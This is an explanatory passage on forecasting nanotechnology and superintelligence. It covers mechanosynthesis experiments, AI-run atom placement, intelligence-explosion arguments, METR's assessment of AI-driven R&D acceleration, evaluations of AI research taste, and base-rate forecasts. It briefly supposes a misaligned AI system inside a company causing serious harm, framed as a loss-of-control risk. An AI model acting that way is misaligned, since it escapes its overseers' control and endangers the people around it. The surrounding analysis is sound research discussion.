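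In the team's simulations, the leading carbon atom bonds to one silicon atom as the surfaces come together. When they separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

The carbon nearly always stays on the silicon, which bond strengths alone would not have predicted. The calculated energy of the carbon–germanium bond is 5.20 electronvolts and that of the new carbon–silicon bond is 5.14, so the new bond should be slightly easier to break. These values were too close to settle the outcome without an experiment. This is a good example of why the US National Research Council committee asked in 2006 for experiments linked to theory.

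### How often it works

Cowie and colleagues repeated four kinds of placement to see how reliable they were. The first two put carbon pairs side by side on the silicon. The other two each added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

| Placement | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
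| Extending one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extending the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the steps are independent, the chance that all four work is about 70%. These yields start from a prepared site, so any failures in removing the hydrogen or the iodine would lower that chance further. The team also placed nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all, in an X shape. At 4 kelvin, single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks.

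The evidence is better for the carbon pairs than for the four-carbon chains. Other experiments had already produced the same pair on silicon by a different method, and the microscope images match simulations of it. Nobody had reported the four-carbon chain before, and its microscope image lacks one feature of the simulated image, which the team attributes to limited resolution. The simulations still strongly favour the chain over the alternatives, so the identification is probably right.

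Nine of the 351 attempts went wrong because the molecule took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. One possible cause is that the molecule bends sideways, a problem Drexler wanted to solve with stiff materials. The extreme cold also helps, because parts shake less. By the formula for thermal motion, a part shakes about half as much at 77 kelvin as at room temperature, and several times less at 4 kelvin. High yields at these temperatures are therefore only indirect evidence about a factory that runs warm.

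A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much depends on preparing the surface. The team used the same molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coat. In a separate set of 197 attempts, the molecule left its carbon on the surface only 107 times (54%). Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. Even when the carbon transferred, it could settle in more than one position. As a result, the team could rarely aim for a particular structure that took more than about five steps.

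They then redesigned the molecule, replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortening the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new version never left its carbon behind. It removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms one at a time. These 163 successes without a failure are impressive, but statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.8%.

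These results partly answer Smalley, who expected reactions to usually give the wrong product. On bare silicon the wrong product formed nearly half the time, but with a prepared site or a better molecule, the intended product usually forms. However, CBN has shown this for only a few reactions, involving hydrogen, carbon and silicon, and Moriarty's point that each surface has its own chemistry still applies.

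### Handing the controls to an AI

Each placement takes a lot of aligning, approaching and checking, so building this way will not get far unless computers take over most of the work. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues trained an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025; published in *ACS Nano* in 2026).

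An image-recognition model finds the molecules, and a matching algorithm assigns each one to a nearby target. A second model chooses the voltage, current and speed with which the tip drags a molecule. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, and the reward rises as the molecule gets closer to its target. Narasimha and colleagues first trained this model on earlier moves, many made with random settings, and then let it improve during construction. They also programmed the tip to drag molecules along the rows of copper atoms, where they slide most easily.

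The system arranged 37 molecules in a grid that makes electrons on the copper surface behave as they do in graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick. The team confirmed this by measuring the surface's electrical conductance. The job took about 900 moves over 25 hours, at roughly a minute each, according to the US Department of Energy release in AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). That is about 24 moves per molecule. Someone occasionally had to repair the tip, according to the release, although it opens by describing 25 hours of work without a human operator. Narasimha and colleagues call the process semi-automated.

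This advances automation more than construction. The molecules slide across the copper without forming new bonds to each other, and the pattern is flat. In a smaller test structure, the team counted a molecule as correctly placed if it was within 0.3 nanometres of its target, about the width of one copper atom. An error of that size would ruin most of CBN's placements. CBN's inverted microscope might be easier to automate in one respect, because a spent or damaged molecule can be swapped for another.

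### The distance to a factory

Errors build up quickly over a long sequence. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, nine steps in a row succeed about 52% of the time (0.93⁹) and a hundred steps about 0.07% (0.93¹⁰⁰). Each step would have to work about 99.3% of the time to give even odds of completing a hundred.

If an operator could detect and undo nine out of ten mistakes, the effective failure rate per step would fall from 7% to 0.7%, and a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about half the time. Blue and colleagues have removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. They call this a preliminary form of error correction.

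A sensible first goal for the hard route would be to build one of Drexler's arms. The arm has ten million atoms, so a microscope placing one atom a minute would need 19 years to build it. To have even odds of finishing without an unrepaired mistake, the microscope would have to average no more than one such mistake in about 14 million steps.

A whole factory is much further away. Drexler's design needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms, each performing a million operations per second, to make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds. A microscope that takes a minute per move would make only 167 moves in that time, so the same job would take 3 × 10²³ microscopes.

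Getting there would therefore require far smaller machines rather than more microscopes, since small parts have less distance to travel and many more of them fit in the same space. Snodin calculates that a cubic centimetre, about the size of a small atomic force microscope, could hold a trillion machines measuring a thousandth of a millimetre on each side. But to make that many, the early machines would have to help build the later ones.

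CBN's molecules also work only once. Each delivers two carbon atoms and weighs about twenty times as much as the carbon it delivers. Making a kilogram of product this way would use up about 20 kilograms of elaborate molecules, so a factory would need reloadable tools. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic article from a cryonics newsletter, points out that Drexler has never denied that molecular manufacturing needs many reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. CBN's experiments provide evidence on whether the basic operation works, but little on whether these other requirements can be met.

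### Is this the early sign Snodin described?

Snodin expected a long period of development that outsiders could easily see before advanced nanotechnology arrived. He thought one of the main ways he could be wrong was that the engineering might be much easier than it looked, most likely because of surprisingly quick progress on the hard route. Part of his evidence for slow progress was that the ability to move atoms with scanning probes did not seem to have improved much since 1989.

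That observation is now out of date. CBN can form strong carbon bonds at chosen sites, build on what it has already placed, and do so hundreds of times with known error rates. These are the early results we would expect if the hard route were going to work, so they make it more likely that mechanosynthesis is practical for at least some materials.

These results are weaker evidence that progress is fast. Snodin already knew about the Canadian project in 2022 and named it as one of the two main efforts on the hard route. The five-year plan announced in 2019 was meant to lead to commercial technology, but by mid-2026 the largest carbon pattern in the company's papers had 18 atoms. The paper on removing single hydrogen atoms and the one on that pattern came out only five months apart, but a company can hold back results and publish them together, so we can't infer much from the dates about how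 quickly the research went. The results are an early but weak sign of the kind Snodin described. They justify watching the field more closely, but bring a working factory only slightly nearer. Whether AI will speed up the work is a separate question that depends on forecasts for AI.

Several further results would be much stronger warnings:

- *Long sequences with repair.* Hundreds of steps in a row, with a computer finding and correcting the mistakes, would show that errors need not limit the size of a product.
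- *Reloadable tools.* A tool that picks up new material and goes back to work would remove the need for a fresh molecule at every step.
- *A moving part.* Even one bearing that turns would allow a direct test of Drexler's friction estimates, which Jones found too low.
- *Machines that build machines.* This would matter most, because it is the only plausible way to get from one device to 10¹⁵.
- *A soft machine that places blocks at chosen sites.* It could work in water at room temperature, and chemists could make billions of copies at once, so this route might grow much faster than the hard one after a late start.

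Money and people are also worth watching. Snodin imagined the field coming to look a bit like AI, with large private companies alongside a lot of university research. He thought a secret government programme was unlikely, and that informed people would probably notice one anyway because the relevant academics would suddenly stop publishing. A halt in publishing is less informative for a private company. CBN has filed patents on its methods and treats the data behind its June paper as intellectual property, so if it stopped publishing, outsiders would struggle to tell a breakthrough from a failure.

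## What are the reasons for and against expecting superintelligence?

The human brain plays the same role in arguments about superintelligence as the ribosome does in arguments about nanofactories. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and can prove theorems, write novels and manage companies, so a physical object can clearly have general intelligence. But this does not prove that anything can be far more intelligent than a brain, so the case for superintelligence also needs the premise that human ability is well below the highest level a machine could reach.

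### Is there much room above human ability?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives physical reasons to expect superintelligence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles in that time. Computers also don't have to fit inside a skull, and a data centre can cover several football pitches. Once a company has trained one system that works as well as a good engineer, it can run thousands of copies and share what one learns with all the others. Bostrom adds that, on the timescale of evolution, people built a technological civilisation almost as soon as they were intelligent enough. We are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one, and there is no reason to think we are near the maximum possible.

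Games offer some direct evidence. Computers overtook the best human players at chess and Go and then kept improving, so the best humans were not close to the limit in either game.

Some tasks leave more room than others for a machine to outperform people. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Some valuable work may also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day three months ahead, because small errors in today's measurements grow too quickly, and long-range political forecasting may be similar. Superintelligence only has to outperform people in virtually all cognitive work, so a few tasks like this would not rule it out, but a large number would. Even where judgement cannot get much better, a machine could still do a month of an expert's work in an hour.

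Superintelligence requires only that a machine does the work better than people do. It could therefore be possible even if some philosophers are right to doubt that a computer could ever understand anything.

### The intelligence explosion argument

The best-known argument that machines would far surpass human intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

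The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In slightly simplified form, it goes:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as humans.
2. If they do, AI that is more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards.
3. If that happens, AI that is far more intelligent than any human will follow soon after that.
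4. Therefore, AI that is far more intelligent than any human will exist.

Chalmers makes every premise conditional on nothing preventing the development it describes, such as a catastrophe or a deliberate decision. He also allows more time than many people do in 2026, with centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step toward superintelligence.

He argues that human-level AI should be possible because blind evolution produced human intelligence, and engineers could imitate the brain if other approaches failed. To go beyond human level, engineers need a method they can extend. Ordinary human reproduction makes intelligent beings but offers no obvious way to make more intelligent ones, whereas a programmer can usually improve a program or run it on a bigger computer.

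In Chalmers's argument, the step to *far* greater intelligence depends on the assumption that a more intelligent system is at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves with each generation, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, so there is no intelligence explosion.

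### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad mainly criticizes the growth assumption, arguing that its defenders have not given it enough support. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad thinks this claim is so ambitious that we should give it a very low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it.

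Chalmers does offer some evidence. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that this confuses design ability with intelligence. The Turing example might show that a little more design ability leads to much greater achievements, but Chalmers's argument also requires a little more intelligence to produce a lot more design ability. Thorstad also considers many of the examples in Bostrom's book plausible descriptions of AI improving rapidly, but not evidence that it will.

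One of his positive reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers pick the easy ones first, and spending on drug and agricultural research now buys much less progress than it used to. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI's own contribution to research grows. In the table below, every doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the first doubling takes a year. The rows differ only in how much each doubling increases the amount of research done per month.

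| Research per month after each doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 7.5 years | 33 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 times as much | 4 weeks | 3.8 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, yet progress slows down in one and explodes in another. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't refute the explosion argument, and Thorstad doesn't present them as decisive. But he is right that anyone who expects an explosion needs evidence about the relative size of the two numbers. The growth in the last row also can't continue forever, since it would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. Limits on chips and energy would eventually end it, and the argument works only if superintelligence arrives before then.

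Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of a job infinitely fast and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the job gets done only ten times as fast. Progress continues, but it stops accelerating. In AI research, the obvious candidate for a bottleneck is computing power, or compute. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a test takes the same time on the same chips however clever the researcher is.

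These objections apply to an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence could arrive without one. If AI kept improving at a steady pace, it might take decades longer to far surpass humans, but it would do so unless progress stopped or human ability turned out to be near the limit of what is possible. Thorstad's argument is therefore a better reason to expect superintelligence later than to think it will never exist.

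### What AI could do by late 2026

Much of this debate used to be about hypothetical machines, but by late 2026 there was evidence from real ones, some of it from mathematics. Hall and Myers (2026) wrote in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI was solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip".

These results are strong evidence that human ability is not the upper limit in mathematics, because mathematicians had not managed to solve the problems. They are weaker evidence about other fields, because in mathematics a computer can check with certainty whether an attempt succeeded, so a model can practise on millions of problems with reliable marks. A decision such as which drug company to buy can't be checked in this way.

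AI has also advanced quickly in the social sciences. In January 2026, Hall and Myers examined whether it could produce an academic paper, from collecting the data to writing up the results. Its results seemed a very big deal to Hall at the time, but by November the same task felt almost trivial.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is the field that matters most for the explosion argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own work. The team saw performance data for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

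The main finding was that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, on an internal index that combines many tests. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. The team was confident that faster growth in the compute used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

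The evidence that outsiders can see is less impressive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump but no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are added.

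If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, derives this roughly as follows.

1. Models improve because companies use more compute to train them and because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.
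2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers might need to be about 10 times as fast just to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12 times, in informal polls. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, had earlier noted that Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. He calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output.

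The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) tests the self-reports by asking what they would mean in practice. If AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best models. He doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. This comparison is a little unfair to the self-reports, because OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than over having no AI. Still, that difference alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

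Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out *training* compute as the explanation, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would want to give them more chips, so it would be odd if Anthropic had not. In a model Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would raise the overall pace by about 24%. Six days later, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that accounting for experimental compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

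Even if AI caused the extra spending on chips, the distinction matters for what happens next, because Anthropic can't keep multiplying its chips as easily as it can improve its software. If the acceleration needs both, compute could become the bottleneck that Thorstad described. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check this because the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

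There is fairly good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the speedup. Google DeepMind caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks in autumn 2026, and Tadepalli sees no good explanation for this if better internal models were keeping the others ahead. He allows that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

Neither side denies that AI is advancing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

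### Choosing which experiments to run

If compute limits AI research, a researcher who learns more from each experiment can make faster progress with the same compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in 20 models and 24 human experts, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model being tested decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes the code. This AI is the same for everyone, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

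The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem. In the simplest case, it would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. Each attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

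Final scores, by contrast, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. Faster doubling of efficiency helps when chips are scarce, but it does not mean that the models' discoveries are improving at the same rate.

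Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for originality by having an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions. They found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature, and most combined or adjusted known methods. But none of the human solutions contained an invention either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time to expect one. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, a good habit that the models rarely showed.

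### Work without a clear score

Unlike most real research, the tasks in *TasteVal* can all be scored quickly and reliably. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional compute for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

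The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose research directions much like the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and made no major changes of direction afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

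A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects and made nearly all the same mistakes. However, there were only two papers, the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and the agents spent six days on questions that had taken the human authors months. By December, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, the model used in the main test, had successors.

At least one newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, still rarely abandoned an idea partway through when Jaffe and Sherburn tested it. When it did cancel an experiment, it typically did so because of a bug in the code. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the human experts typically changed one thing per experiment.

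AI models seem to have particular trouble judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. In political science, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

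AI models are clearly better at work that has a clear score than at work that does not, but it is less certain whether this gap is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how the work would be scored, and the efficiency of both models they tried fell by about half. If efficiency really doubles every three months, that loss puts a model only three months behind. Four tasks are too few to rely on, and the models still had a well-defined problem to solve, but the result is a reason not to assume that a weakness on open-ended work will last. Anthropic's internal figures, as reported by The Decoder, also show a sharp rise since early 2026 in how often Claude solves open-ended coding problems.

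### From AI research to every other field

Tadepalli argues that becoming better than any human at AI research would not by itself make AI better than people at everything else. Lifland and colleagues model the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that dominates top experts in virtually all fields as another milestone of AI research, so in their model anything that speeds up the research also brings that milestone closer. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually reject this assumption. They think progress in other fields will have to wait for things outside the laboratory, such as data on how experts in those fields work and whether their decisions turn out well. METR's report should not change their minds, because it covers only the automation of AI research. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to argue for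 it.

An AI that is very good at AI research might be able to master other fields too, because learning a new field is itself a problem in AI research. A human surgeon becomes an expert after a few thousand operations, so it must be possible to learn surgery from far less data than today's models need. The AI could look for learning methods that do this, design simulations, and decide which data would be most worth collecting. Where feedback is slow, as with the effects of an education policy, human experts are short of data too, and the AI only has to outperform them.

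A short path is also more likely because some of the difficulty has to be overcome before the superhuman researcher arrives. No company would rely on AI alone if the AI abandoned ambitious projects after ten hours and couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one, so a system that met the definition would already be capable of open-ended judgement in at least one field.

The main uncertainty is how much of that judgement would carry over to other fields. If knowing when a result is convincing or when to give up on an idea is mostly a general skill, success in AI research would be a big step towards success in every field. If it comes mostly from long experience of a particular subject, each field would need its own data, and some of that would take years to gather. The evidence available in 2026 cannot settle this. The best test would be whether a model that has improved greatly at open-ended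 AI research also improves, without further training, at something like medicine or diplomacy.

### A transformative technology held back by institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their position is easy to mistake for scepticism about AI. In 2025, two of them described AI as "normal technology", in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and contrasted this with treating it as something like a separate species (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

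They see advanced AI as a general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits. They think how fast it transforms society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly its capabilities improve. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability, but in need of serious reform. They also think society should use many kinds of defence against AI's risks besides aligning the models, and that the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

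Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. The first expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle to changing society. It includes heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second takes existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them. In medicine, for example, someone in the first camp says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and someone in the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply but think the discussion should then turn to how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

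They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to measure progress towards it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence is partly the two rejected papers, which come from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. For the reasons above, there is better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

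### Capability and its effects

Several of these disputes are about what AI will be able to do, including how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, whether the acceleration will compound, and whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Better measurements could in principle settle all of them.

The dispute over medicine is about AI's effects. Two people could agree on how good AI will be at designing drugs in 2030 and still disagree by decades about when patients will benefit, because one expects regulators and hospitals to adapt quickly and the other doesn't. Since transformative AI is defined by its effects, someone could expect superintelligence soon and transformative AI much later, or the reverse.

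Slow adoption would do little to reduce some dangers. A misaligned system inside an AI company could cause serious harm before hospitals or courts had changed at all, so for someone worried mainly about loss of control, the disputes about capability matter more than those about adoption.

The two kinds of dispute overlap where AI needs results from the outside world to improve. A five-year clinical trial delays a cure, which is an effect on society. But if an AI needs the results of many such trials to become better than the best doctors, the trials also delay that capability.

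## How can a probability be put on a technology that has never existed?

Someone deciding in 2026 whether to fund safety research can't wait for better measurements to settle these disputes. They need at least a rough probability now, for technologies that have no past cases to count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* and also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough and contested estimates because they have nothing better. Forecasters mostly get such estimates by breaking the question into steps, using base rates, extending trends or asking experts.

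### Breaking the question into steps

Snodin reaches a 5–25% chance that consequential APM is feasible by multiplying a 50% chance that complex APM is feasible by a 10–50% chance that consequential APM is feasible if complex APM is. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, "feasible" means that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology, whatever the cost. Snodin knows of no convincing argument that complex APM is impossible, but he would not be very surprised if it were. Atoms come in a limited number of kinds and sizes, so it may be impossible to arrange them into the necessary parts.

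Drexler's calculations support the second step, but the machinery might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain, or there might be no design that achieves the speeds the theory allows.

A chain lets readers see exactly where they disagree. Someone impressed by CBN's experiments could raise the first step to 60%, leave the second unchanged and get 6–30%.

Snodin can multiply his two numbers because the second already assumes that the first step succeeds. Errors are more likely with long chains, because people are inclined to judge each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. Suppose Drexler's factory needs low friction, stable surfaces, selective pumps and a complete set of reactions, and someone gives each an even chance. Multiplying the four chances gives about 6%.

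But all four depend partly on whether Drexler's method for estimating how tiny parts behave is reliable. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that each condition has a 90% chance of holding if the method is reliable and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each condition still has an even chance overall, but the chance of all four is now ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Treating the conditions as independent made the factory look five times less likely than this. The connection also means that evidence against one condition counts against the others, so Jones's finding that Drexler's friction estimates were too low is a reason to be more doubtful about the pumps as well.

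A chain also covers only one route to the goal. Snodin's estimate for advanced nanotechnology as a whole, 20–70%, is about three times his estimate for consequential APM because it also includes machines that work on other principles.

Even when the steps in a calculation are well chosen, the result is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Each was the chance of a laboratory infection multiplied by the chance of a biosecurity failure, yet the two differed by a factor of more than ten million.

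For complicated systems, Beard and colleagues see more promise in Bayesian networks than in fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that combines the chances of individual failures using "and" and "or". A Bayesian network also records how the chance of one event depends on others, so it could include the four conditions' shared dependence on Drexler's methods. But someone has to supply those conditional probabilities, and for a nanofactory most would be guesses.

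### Base rates when nobody has succeeded

Nobody has built either technology, but people have been working towards both for decades, and their failure so far is evidence about how hard the technologies are to build. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this evidence to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He built on the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

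The method treats each year of work as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, the forecaster starts by imagining one success and *b* failures, with a larger *b* for a harder problem. The chance of success in the first year is the share of these imagined trials that succeed, 1/(1+*b*).

Every real year of failure then adds one to the failures. After *m* such years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b*+*m*)/(*b*+*m*+1), and the chance for the year after that is (*b*+*m*+1)/(*b*+*m*+2). If we multiply *n* of these fractions together, everything cancels except (*b*+*m*)/(*b*+*m*+*n*). The chance of success within the next *n* years is therefore

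*n*/(*b* + *m* + *n*).

For nanotechnology we can start counting in 1986, when Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, so *m* is 40 in 2026. For AI, the usual starting point is the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so *m* is 70. The year 2040 is 14 years away.

| Chance of success in the first year | *b* | Advanced nanotechnology by 2040 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9% | 8% |
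| 1 in 300 | 299 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The first row uses Laplace's rule, which is far too optimistic here. It implies that AI researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and his central value is 1 in 300.

That choice largely determines the answer. The chance for nanotechnology falls about twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, even though the forty years of failure are the same in every row. The starting date matters much less once *b* is large. If we count from Feynman's 1959 lecture instead, the 1-in-300 estimate for nanotechnology falls only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

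Davidson chose his range by looking at several reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but this leaves out the fields that failed. The data are better for well-known mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

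Nanotechnology fits the most relevant class badly, because Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards APM in 2015. With so few people working on it, APM is less likely to be developed in any given year, but the past decades without success are also only weak evidence that it is difficult. Davidson deals with a similar problem for AI by treating each increase in research effort or training compute, rather than each year, as a trial. Because both were growing quickly, more trials fall in the near future, which raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% using research effort and 15% using compute.

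The formula also assumes that success is possible. Davidson's central estimate includes a 10% chance that AGI can never be built. For nanotechnology, a reader of Snodin might put that chance at 50%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and after allowing for the failures so far, these adjustments lower the chance of success by 2040 to about 3% for AGI and 2% for nanotechnology. Most of the difference comes from doubt about feasibility, because the base rates are nearly the same.

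The method's worst weakness is that it ignores all progress short of success. A year in which AI solves long-standing problems in mathematics counts as one failure, just like a year in which nothing works. Davidson also tried models in which several steps have to succeed in order. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple version's, because the models contained no information about how many steps remained.

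He offered the method only as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at such evidence. When METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, he made what he called a strong update towards shorter timelines (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A base rate is more useful for advanced nanotechnology, where there is much less progress to measure.

### Extending trends

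To use evidence of progress, a forecaster has to measure it and estimate how much more is needed. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 did this for AI with compute. It worked roughly as follows:

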